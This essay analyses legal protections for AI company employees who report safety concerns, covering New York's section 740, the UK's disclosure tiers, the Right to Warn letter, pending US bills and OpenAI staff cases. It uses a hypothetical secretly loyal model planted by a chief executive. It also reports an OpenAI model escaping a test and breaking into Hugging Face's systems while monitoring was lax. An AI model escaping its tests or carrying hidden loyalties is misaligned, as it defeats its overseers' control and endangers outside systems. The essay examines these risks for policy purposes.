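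The September decision rested mostly on procedural grounds, so the board's view of the issue itself remains somewhat uncertain, according to Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions*. But the board had already applied similar reasoning in March, when it accepted that a New York hospital would have dismissed a technician regardless of her union activity (Bloomberg Law's *New Labor Board Backs Hospital Firing Despite Protected Activity* (2026)). An AI company that consistently dismisses people who leak could make a similar argument.

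Employees cannot sue under the act themselves, so they also depend on the board to act for them. In 2022 a group of SpaceX staff circulated an open letter inside the company criticising the public statements of its chief executive, Elon Musk. In 2024 the board issued a complaint alleging that SpaceX had illegally dismissed eight employees over the letter. The board dropped the case on 9 February 2026 (Labor Relations Update, *NLRB Relinquishes Jurisdiction Over SpaceX, Abandoning Yearslong Legal Battle*, 2026) after accepting an opinion from the National Mediation Board, which oversees labour relations at railways and airlines, that SpaceX came under that agency instead.

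The board therefore never ruled on whether the eight engineers' letter was protected. Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026) took the dismissal as a sign that the board would also avoid future cases against SpaceX. Since SpaceX owns xAI, xAI could argue that its AI researchers are outside the act too, although they have little to do with transport.

### One private-sector employee who goes public

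An engineer who gives an interview alone, without speaking for colleagues, usually cannot rely on the National Labor Relations Act. If the engineer works for a federal contractor, an earlier report to an inspector general is protected, but the interview is not. Both contractor statutes state that they do not authorise employers to punish other disclosures, but the engineer cannot sue under that wording, and a company doesn't need authorisation to punish at-will staff.

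Inviting colleagues to join the warning could bring the engineer under the labour act if the warning also concerns their working conditions, but it would also make the company more likely to hear about the plan. If only two people know about a hidden training run, the engineer may have no safe colleague to ask.

At a company with no federal contracts, the engineer has even fewer options. Securities law may protect a report to the SEC if the company has deceived investors, and state law may protect a report of a crime. But if the model is dangerous but legal, and the company has described it honestly, these federal laws would not protect the engineer for warning a reporter, and generally would not for warning a government agency. Bills in Congress would protect some of these warnings.

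## New York and the United Kingdom: laws that set conditions for going past the employer

New York law protects an engineer who warns the government about a dangerous but legal AI model, which federal law usually does not, but the engineer normally has to tell the employer first. In the United Kingdom, an engineer can go straight to a suitable regulator, though telling a newspaper is protected only under stricter conditions. Google and OpenAI have offices in both New York and London, so colleagues on the same project may be covered by different laws.

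### Section 740: notice before an outside report

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers private-sector employees, former employees and individual contractors. It protects people who disclose a practice they reasonably believe breaks a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

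Employees may report to a supervisor or a public body. A supervisor is someone who directs the employee's work or has managerial authority to correct the problem. Public bodies include Congress, state legislatures, courts, the police and any federal, state or local agency. The EU's AI Office is not a public body in this sense, so an engineer in New York who reports only to that office probably has no claim under section 740.

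An employee can tell a supervisor at any time. Before telling a public body, they must make "a good faith effort" to notify the employer through a supervisor, and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. The law does not specify how long that is. A month might be reasonable for a flaw in record-keeping, but hardly for a model that goes to a customer in ten days. Because the law requires only an effort to notify, an unanswered email to the right manager may be enough.

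The duty applies only to people who disclose to a public body on their own initiative, not to those who give information to a body already investigating the practice or who refuse to take part in the practice. If the attorney general has opened an investigation into a model's safety tests, an engineer can answer the investigators' questions without warning a manager.

An amendment to New York's whistleblower law, signed in October 2021, extended protection to employees who reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law (Caffera, 2021, *New York expands protections for whistleblowers*). Employees previously had to prove an actual violation. The amendment also created exceptions to the duty to notify the employer.

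### The five exceptions

An employee who meets any one of the exceptions can go to a public body at once.

**Imminent danger.** Employees need not notify their employer first where "there is an imminent and serious danger to the public health or safety". This is the only exception that does not mention what the employee believed or what someone could reasonably expect, so a court might require proof that the danger existed. An engineer who reasonably misread a test result could then lose protection for skipping notice. It is also unclear whether a danger is imminent when a company will release a model tomorrow but any attack using it is months away.

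**Destruction of evidence.** The employee must reasonably believe that telling the supervisor would lead to destruction of evidence or other concealment. An order to delete training logs would be good grounds for this belief, as under the EU directive. The exception also covers concealment without destruction, such as moving a hidden training run to another company's computers.

**A supervisor who already knows.** The employee must reasonably believe that the supervisor knows about the practice and will not correct it. Both beliefs are easy to justify if the supervisor ordered the practice. If the supervisor has only heard about it, the employee needs some reason to expect inaction, such as an earlier complaint that the supervisor dismissed.

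**Danger to a child.** Notice is unnecessary if someone could reasonably expect the practice to endanger the welfare of a minor. This could help an employee who finds that a company's chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves.

**Physical harm.** The employee must reasonably believe that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to someone. Fear of dismissal does not count, presumably because section 740 already forbids employers from punishing employees for telling a supervisor.

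Suppose the engineer who discovered the chief executive's secretly loyal model works in New York. The chief executive already knows about the model and has good reason to hide the evidence, but the company could argue that the engineer should have told their own manager, who knew nothing. The law refers to "the supervisor" without specifying which one when a company has several. The engineer could respond more strongly with evidence that the manager would have passed the complaint to the chief executive.

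### What section 740 does for the press

A newspaper is neither a supervisor nor a public body, and notifying the employer first does not change that. An employee could argue that a public statement "objects to" the practice, because section 740 protects objections without specifying a recipient. A court would probably reject this argument because, as the Ninth Circuit reasoned in *Tides*, accepting it would leave the list of recipients with little purpose.

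An employee who tests the argument in court could have to pay the employer's legal fees, which section 740 allows a court to order if the claim had no basis in law or fact. The employer also has a defence if it acted on grounds other than the protected report, such as the employee's breach of its rules on talking to the press.

An employee who wins can get their job back, lost wages and legal costs. The court can add a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. The employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury.

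The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025), a bill introduced that April, would keep the notice duty but also protect reports of illegal or dangerous activity that "will occur", whereas the current text refers to practices in the present tense. Employees could win by showing that the report was one motivating factor in the employer's action, though the employer could limit the remedies by proving it would have acted the same way regardless.

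### The RAISE Act lost its whistleblower section

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places duties similar to those in SB 53 on frontier developers, but it has no whistleblower protection of its own.

The first draft of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), introduced in March 2025, would have barred large developers from punishing employees who told the company or the attorney general about a serious risk of "critical harm", even if the company had obeyed the law. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The draft covered contractors, unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and corporate officers. It did not require them to tell the company first, so it would have removed section 740's notice duty for these risks.

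The New York State Senate dropped this section from the version of the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 and the governor signed that December. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, wrongly attributes the removal to amendments that the governor signed in March 2026.

The final act still helps employees a little by making more conduct illegal. Under the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Like SB 53, the act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who reports a breach of these duties to the state can rely on section 740, subject to the notice duty and its exceptions.

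Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An employee could use this channel, but most such incidents involve harm that has already happened. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The office is also still being set up. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. By November the office had opened a registration portal for large developers, and the attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

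In September 2026, the attorney general invited any AI worker with relevant inside knowledge to share it with the office, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*. The invitation could mislead workers who do not know section 740, because it does not remove their duty to notify a supervisor. If an engineer reports anonymously through the portal without telling a supervisor, and the company later identifies and dismisses them, they will need one of the five exceptions to be protected.

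Congress could displace the RAISE Act and leave section 740 in force. A bipartisan draft described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but not laws of general application.

### The British tiers

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added the UK's rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. The rules protect workers, including many agency staff, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves.

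Whoever receives the disclosure, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. The problem can be past, present or likely, so an engineer may report a release planned for next week. The act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, so an engineer who reveals classified details of a military model may have no protection.

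Section 43C adds no further conditions for a report to the employer. It also protects a report to another organisation that the worker reasonably believes is responsible for the problem. Section 43D covers disclosures made while getting legal advice, and section 43E covers reports to a minister by staff of bodies whose members are appointed by ministers.

Section 43F covers disclosures to a prescribed person, an authority that the government has named in regulations for certain subjects. The worker must reasonably believe that the problem falls within that authority's subjects and that the information and any allegation are "substantially true". They do not have to tell the employer first.

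Section 43G covers wider disclosures, including those to the press. The worker must meet all of these requirements:

- they reasonably believe that the information and any allegation are substantially true;
- they do not make the disclosure for personal gain;
- it is reasonable to make the disclosure in all the circumstances;
- at least one of three further conditions applies.

The worker meets the last requirement if they reasonably believe that the employer will punish them for reporting to it or to a prescribed person, or if they have already disclosed substantially the same information to either. They also meet it if they reasonably believe that the employer will probably conceal or destroy evidence if told, but only if no prescribed person covers the problem. Article 15 of the EU directive has no such restriction.

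To decide whether the disclosure was reasonable, a tribunal considers who received it, how serious the problem is, and whether it is continuing or likely to happen. It also considers whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer. If there was an earlier report, the tribunal looks at what the employer or authority did about it and whether the worker followed any authorised internal procedure. An engineer who gives a specialist journalist a summary of failed tests would be easier to defend than one who posts the full test data online.

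Section 43H covers exceptionally serious failures. The worker must still reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not seek personal gain, and must act reasonably, especially in choosing whom to tell. But the section does not require an earlier report, or a fear of punishment or loss of evidence. The tribunal decides whether the failure is exceptionally serious, and the worker's sincere belief that it is would not be enough. A model about to help terrorists make a pathogen would be a strong candidate, but an overstated benchmark score would not.

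### Two disclosures to the media

In *Kay v Northumbria Healthcare NHS Trust* (2001), the manager of a hospital ward for elderly people complained internally about a shortage of beds, and his employer told him there was no money. When the hospital planned to move some of his patients to a gynaecology ward, he wrote a satirical open letter to the prime minister for the local newspaper. The trust dismissed him for unprofessional conduct and for damaging its reputation.

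The employment tribunal held that the letter was protected. Kay had already raised the problem with his employer and had no reasonable expectation that it would act, and the matter was of serious public concern. An AI engineer whose managers have heard about a failed safety test and refused to delay the release could make a similar argument. It would be weaker if the engineer had complained only on the morning of the disclosure, because a tribunal would ask what the employer could reasonably have done by then.

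In a more recent case, Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, leaked emails to the BBC about the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. The department withdrew her security clearance and dismissed her. In 2025 an employment tribunal in London ruled in her favour. It found that she acted reasonably in going to the national broadcaster when another whistleblower had already made relevant information public and ministers were disputing it. That reasoning could help an AI employee who corrects a company's public denial, though neither decision binds later tribunals.

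### Which authorities could hear a concern about a model

The UK has no general AI regulator, so a worker has to work out which existing authority covers the concern. The Information Commissioner covers the misuse of personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority covers breaches of consumer and competition law. A false claim to investors might go to the Financial Conduct Authority, and a serious fraud against a customer might go to the Serious Fraud Office.

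The Health and Safety Executive may be the best choice for reporting physical danger. Its remit includes risks to the public from work activities. This could cover a company developing a model that helps make nerve agents, although the executive mostly deals with hazards such as machinery and chemicals. The worker needs only a reasonable belief that the problem falls within that remit.

Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons, but only for problems that another prescribed person covers. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was not on the list in 2025, and neither were ordinary police forces. A worker who sent test results to either would probably have to meet the conditions in section 43G or 43H, just as they would if they went to a newspaper.

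If no authority on the list covers a danger from AI, the worker can rely on the condition about destroyed evidence to go to the press. If the government made the AI Security Institute a prescribed person, workers could report to an authority more easily, but they could no longer rely on that condition for the subjects the institute covered.

Recent reforms have not changed the tiers. In June 2025 the government extended the list so that workers could report breaches of trade, transport and financial sanctions to the departments responsible. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the kinds of wrongdoing workers may report from April 2026. Neither change gives AI staff a dedicated authority to report to.

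### When the report concerns the boss

New York's exceptions matter when an employee goes to an authority, while most of the British conditions matter when a worker goes to the press. The two laws also treat an employee's suspicions about the boss differently.

| What the employee reasonably believes | New York: may skip notice and go to a public body | UK: meets a section 43G condition for going to the press |
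|---|---|---|
| The boss will destroy evidence | Yes | Only if no prescribed person covers the problem |
| The boss already knows and will not act | Yes | No, unless the employee has already reported it |
| The boss will dismiss them for reporting | No | Yes |

Even where the table shows "yes" for the UK, the worker must also satisfy the rest of section 43G.

If the engineer with the secretly loyal model works in London, the most obvious subjects for a report are fraud and breach of the company's contract with its customer. The engineer can take suspected fraud straight to the Serious Fraud Office without having to show that the chief executive would hide the evidence. To go straight to a newspaper, the engineer could rely on a well-founded fear of dismissal, but would have to explain why contacting an authority was not the more reasonable step. In New York, the engineer would have to justify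 not notifying the employer first, and section 740 would not protect a report to a newspaper.

### Whether the law should require notice

A company can often fix a problem faster than an authority can, because a manager can delay a release within an hour, while a regulator may need weeks to find someone who understands the model. The employee may also have misunderstood what they found. Safety teams sometimes deliberately train a model to have a hidden loyalty to see whether their tests detect it, and asking a manager first might prevent a false accusation.

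The objection to notifying the employer first is that it warns the wrongdoer. A chief executive who learns of the complaint could bring the release forward or delete the training logs, and an employee's later legal claim over being punished would not restore the logs.

As written, New York's exceptions address much of this objection. In practice, the engineer has to decide alone whether an exception applies, before seeing how the company reacts, and may later have to defend that decision to a jury. Someone who is unsure may notify the company to be safe, even when they suspect the chief executive.

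The British approach to reporting to regulators seems better for misconduct by company leaders. Workers can still ask a manager whether there is an innocent explanation, and that is the easiest kind of report to protect under the law, but they do not lose protection by going to the right regulator first. A New York engineer who decides not to notify the employer first should record, before contacting the attorney general, who already knew about the misconduct and why the engineer expected it to be concealed.

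## The Right to Warn letter and the AI whistleblower bills in Congress

An engineer at a private AI company with no federal contracts has little federal protection for warning anyone about a dangerous but legal model. The proposals to change this differ most over public warnings. In the 2024 Right to Warn letter, a group of AI company staff asked their employers to accept public warnings under certain conditions. The main whistleblower bill in Congress would protect reports to the employer and the government, in any order, but it doesn't mention the press.

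### What the letter asked for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 June 2024, called on AI companies to commit to four principles. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who were still at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all well-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

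The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and know a great deal about their models' risks that they don't have to disclose. Until governments supervise these companies effectively, they wrote, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking to anyone except the companies, and whistleblower laws mostly covered illegal conduct.

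Under the first principle, a company would not forbid staff to criticise it over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away financial benefits they had already earned. Under the second, it would give them an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Under the third, it would let them raise concerns with any of these, or with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.

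Under the fourth principle, the company would promise not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". In return, the signatories accept that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should use the company's anonymous reporting process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, staff would remain free to go straight to the public.

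This gives companies a reason to build a good channel, because a company without one cannot fault an employee for not using one. The EU directive lacks this incentive because an employee must meet one of its conditions for public disclosure even if the employer's channel is useless. But the directive is law, while the letter only asks companies for promises, so the letter does not protect an engineer whose employer never made them.

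### What counts as adequate, and who would judge

The letter only outlines what an adequate process would be. The process must be anonymous, and under the second principle staff should be able to verify that it is. It must also reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. A hotline to the compliance office would not be enough. SB 53's anonymous channel would also fall short on its own, because the law requires it to reach the company's directors but no regulator or outside expert.

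The letter doesn't say who decides whether a process is adequate. A company would be inclined to approve its own process, while an employee who wanted to speak to a journalist would have a reason to find fault with it. If a company wrote the fourth principle into its contracts, a court might eventually decide, but only after the employee had taken the risk of speaking publicly. It would be better for an independent body to assess each company's process in advance.

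The letter also sets no deadline after which a process counts as failed, so an employee whose board has been silent for two weeks would have to guess whether that was long enough.

In cases of leadership misconduct, the bigger problem is that the fourth principle has no exception for emergencies once an adequate process exists. If the San Francisco engineer's company had such a process, the principle, read literally, would require the engineer to use it and wait for it to fail, even though the secretly loyal model goes to the customer in ten days. The engineer could reply that a process too slow to stop the delivery was never adequate. That seems a fair reading, but the company could dispute it.

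The third principle might help, because it lets staff warn the public as long as they don't reveal trade secrets. Under the fourth, however, "concerns" should go through the process first, and it is unclear whether this means all concerns or only those involving confidential information. Even if it means only the latter, it may still cover a warning about the hidden training, because the existence of that training may itself be confidential.

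### Whom S. 1792 would let employees tell

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, would bind employers if Congress passed it. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House, according to the National Whistleblower Center.

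Inside the company, people could report to a supervisor or to anyone else working for the employer whom they reasonably believe can investigate, discover, stop or otherwise address the misconduct. This is more forgiving than the contractor statutes, because an engineer who reports to the wrong colleague would still be protected if the mistake was reasonable. But an outside director might not count as "working for" the company, so reporting only to the board's independent members could be risky.

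Outside the company, the bill protects reports to the appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. It doesn't limit the agencies to federal ones, so a state attorney general would probably qualify. It also protects people who start or assist an official investigation.

The text joins these recipients with "or" and requires no particular order. It would protect someone who tells only a manager, which Dodd-Frank does not. It would also protect someone who goes directly to a senator without first giving the employer the notice that New York's section 740 normally requires.

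The list omits the press and the independent expert organisations that the Right to Warn signatories wanted included. A court would probably follow the reasoning in *Tides* and treat the omissions as deliberate. An engineer who sent alarming test results to a university laboratory would therefore be in much the same legal position as one who sent them to a newspaper.

### What they could report

S. 1792 covers three subjects:

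- a breach of federal law related to AI, or committed while developing, deploying or using it;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature, because an employee can report a danger without identifying a broken law. The danger also doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the same standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe.

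They illustrate the gap in current law with an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any existing law would have protected the employee. Under S. 1792, the employee would have a good claim if they could explain which safeguard was likely to fail and what the model might then do.

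The bill would also cover much leadership misconduct. If an executive used the company's model to break into a rival's network, an employee could report it as a federal crime, whereas SB 53 excludes such an attack from its definition of catastrophic risk because a person directed it. The engineer with the secretly loyal model could report a suspected fraud on the customer or a danger to national security. But a breach of SB 53 is not in itself a breach of federal law, so staff who reported only that would still need state law to protect them.

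The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" in the bill's wording on danger may mean that an employee has to show both that a danger exists and that the company handled it badly. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by the whistleblower support group AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), would delete the phrase because the bill does not define it.

The phrase could also in effect require staff to report to the company first, which the rest of the bill does not. If an engineer went straight to a regulator, the company could argue that it had not failed to respond to a danger nobody had told it about. The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the company had failed to act, and the argument would be weak if the chief executive had created the danger. It would be stronger if a junior researcher found a flaw and wrote to Congress the same day. Deleting the phrase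 would remove the argument.

### Who would be protected, and how fast

The bill covers only current and former employees and independent contractors, as AIWI, which supports it, notes. A freelance tester would be protected, but protection is less certain for someone employed by an outside testing firm. Their own firm could not punish them for a protected report, but if the AI company responded by cancelling the firm's contract, it could argue that it had never employed that person.

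S. 1792 would protect only a "lawful act" of providing information. An engineer who broke the law to get the evidence could lose protection, even if the report went to the right agency. A confidentiality agreement would be less of an obstacle, because no contract could waive the rights the bill creates. An employer also could not use an arbitration clause to keep a claim out of court.

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless they had caused the delay in bad faith. A successful employee would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

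S. 1792 combines the complaint procedure of Sarbanes-Oxley with the more generous remedies of Dodd-Frank. It applies Dodd-Frank's long deadlines only to the lawsuit. The complaint that has to come first follows the procedures of an aviation law, so an employee may not have years to file it.

The engineer could write to the Attorney General on the day of the discovery, because the 180-day wait does not apply to the warning. But if the company fired the engineer the next morning, the engineer might go six months without pay before they could ask a judge for help.

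### Three later proposals

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried to attach whistleblower protections to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali and colleagues describe the protections as nearly identical to those in S. 1792 and think this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. S. 1792 already covers contractors, though they write that the amendment improves on the bill by covering them.

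The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as amendment 6115, "ordered to lie on the table", which means the Senate had received it and could take it up later, not that senators had rejected it. It was one of more than 200 amendments to the defence bill that senators filed that day.

The same month, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Samp, Tobey and colleagues in *US Federal*, the draft includes whistleblower protections, along with reporting duties and audits for frontier developers. Sayidali and colleagues write that it shares the strengths of S. 1792 "to an extent", including protection for reports inside and outside the company.

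Obernolte and Trahan then turned the draft's section on frontier AI into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported in July. As introduced, the bill omits the draft's whistleblower protections and has no rule against retaliation, much like New York's RAISE Act after the legislature removed its whistleblower section.

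| | Who may be told | Last recorded stage in 2026 | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Employer, agencies or Congress, in any order | Senate committee, June | None stated |
| Defence bill amendment | Nearly the same as S. 1792 | Filed in the Senate, June | None reported |
| Great American AI Act | Employer and outside bodies | Discussion draft, June | Suspends some state AI laws for three years |
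| FRONTIER Act | Anyone may report incidents to the Commerce Department, but without protection from retaliation | House committee, September | Limits state duties on AI developers in three areas |

Supporters have pressed for faster action. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee considering S. 1792 (Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse,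 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The FRONTIER Act: a fast authority, but no protection for informants

The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to set up a confidential channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. An employee could use it. As in New York, officials would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review those from the public.

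The bill's definition of an incident includes an unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt. That might cover the hidden training in the engineer's case, although the company would argue that its chief executive had authorised it.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If there was no time to warn the company, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without notice, based on a preliminary assessment. The order would take effect once the company received it and could last 45 days. Anyone who wilfully violated it could face up to ten years in prison.

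It would be much better to tell an official with that power than one who might take months to open an enquiry. But the Secretary has to learn of the danger first, and the employee most likely to report it would have to find legal protection elsewhere. The definition of catastrophic risk is also close to SB 53's, so it excludes a cyberattack that an executive directs.

The largest developers would have to hire licensed independent organisations to assess their handling of catastrophic risk at least every six months. These assessors could interview staff and would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. They resemble the independent experts in the Right to Warn letter, but the bill doesn't give employees an anonymous way to reach them or protect anyone who answers their questions candidly.

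### What would happen to state protections

S. 1792 doesn't mention state law, so an employee could probably still rely on a state statute that offered more protection. The other two House proposals would override some state rules. Scott Peters, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, defended it as a uniform standard that would replace a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

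DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could displace three states' frontier developer laws. *A view from DC*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes this as making the states' model national, including its whistleblower protections. But New York's final act has none, and a federal rule would help Californians only if it covered at least as much as their state's SB 53.

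The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It does not mention whistleblowing, and it preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should therefore remain in force. SB 53's whistleblower rules are harder to classify because they do target AI developers. Its ban on retaliation is not obviously a transparency duty, but a company might argue that its requirement to set up an internal reporting channel is one.

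The FRONTIER Act would also give employees more violations to report, because it would require large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and ban knowingly false statements in transparency reports. An employee in California who reported a breach to the government could rely on section 1102.5 for protection, even though the bill itself offers none.

### Whether Congress should protect public warnings

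The argument for adding the public to the list of recipients in S. 1792 is that everyone now on the list might fail to act. A regulator may have no power over a danger that breaks no law, and a member of Congress can ask questions but cannot stop a release. A newspaper report could at least warn the customer, and other people who might be harmed, before the model arrived.

The argument against public disclosure is that it cannot be limited to people who need the information. A regulator can safely receive prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, or a description of an unrepaired security flaw, but a newspaper's readers may include people who would use them. Publishing training methods could also give a competitor years of research. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors addressed such risks by letting developers remove trade secrets and details of their safeguards from the reports they must publish.

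Many public warnings would not reveal dangerous technical details. If an engineer reveals that a model failed its biological weapons test and will be released on Friday, an attacker learns very little. Revealing the prompts that produced the failure would be much more dangerous. Congress could protect the warning without protecting publication of the prompts.

The distinction would not always be easy to apply. A company might claim that the test result was a trade secret, and the engineer would have to decide what to leave out without a regulator's help. Protecting disclosures to the press might also lose the bill votes. Even so, Congress could still let staff choose freely between reporting to their employer and to the government, and protect a public warning only if an authority had failed to act or the danger was too urgent to wait. It could also require the person to leave out technical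 details that the public did not need. This would be close to the letter's fourth principle, but would add an exception for emergencies.

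## OpenAI staff from 2023 to 2026: the routes they took and what followed

Between 2023 and 2026, people at OpenAI took concerns to the company's board, a federal agency, state attorneys general, the press and outside safety researchers. Some of them lost their jobs, and the company disputes their explanations of why. These cases cannot show which route usually works best, because they include only concerns that became public and not those that managers resolved quietly.

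### The executives who went to the board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, who was a director at the time of the dismissal, said on a podcast in May 2024 that two executives had brought screenshots to the board in October 2023 and said they could not trust him.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, gave a fuller account under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He testified that the independent directors had asked him for a memo, and that he wrote 52 pages accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman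 would find a way to make the discussions go away.

Murati described a different order in a public statement in March 2024, writing that she had given Altman her criticisms directly and repeated them to directors only when they approached her.

Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, Toner and a third director gave up their board seats. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review. According to the summary, the review found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or security, and that his conduct had not made the dismissal necessary. OpenAI also announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

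Keeping the memo from Altman gave the directors time to act before he could respond, but also meant they didn't hear his side. Sutskever testified that he had relied on Murati for some claims without checking them with the other people involved, and that the board had rushed. Both executives left OpenAI in 2024, but that does not show that the company punished either for speaking to the board.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

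Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets. On a podcast in June 2024, he said he had first shown it to colleagues and some company leaders. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to some of the directors. He said human resources then gave him a formal warning for doing so.

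OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for alleged leaking, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that he disputed this, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive, and that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

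Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him that, without the security memo, he would have received a warning instead of losing his job. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation". *OpenAI #8*, a blog post by thezvi from that June, presents the details as Aschenbrenner's own version. The public evidence does not show which document mattered more.

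That month OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board. His appointment may have strengthened the board's knowledge of security, but there is no public evidence that the memo led to it.

### Two disputes over internal warnings in 2026

Other staff took their concerns to executives. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Sayidali and colleagues note that the dismissal came within weeks of her objection and that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. The timing alone does not show whether she was dismissed for objecting or for the alleged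 discrimination.

The second warning came months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by members of Congress that cites the *New York Times* and is described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Better monitoring might not have prevented the break-in, but on the day of the letter OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead.

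### Daniel Kokotajlo refuses to sign

Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI became more powerful. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares were worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

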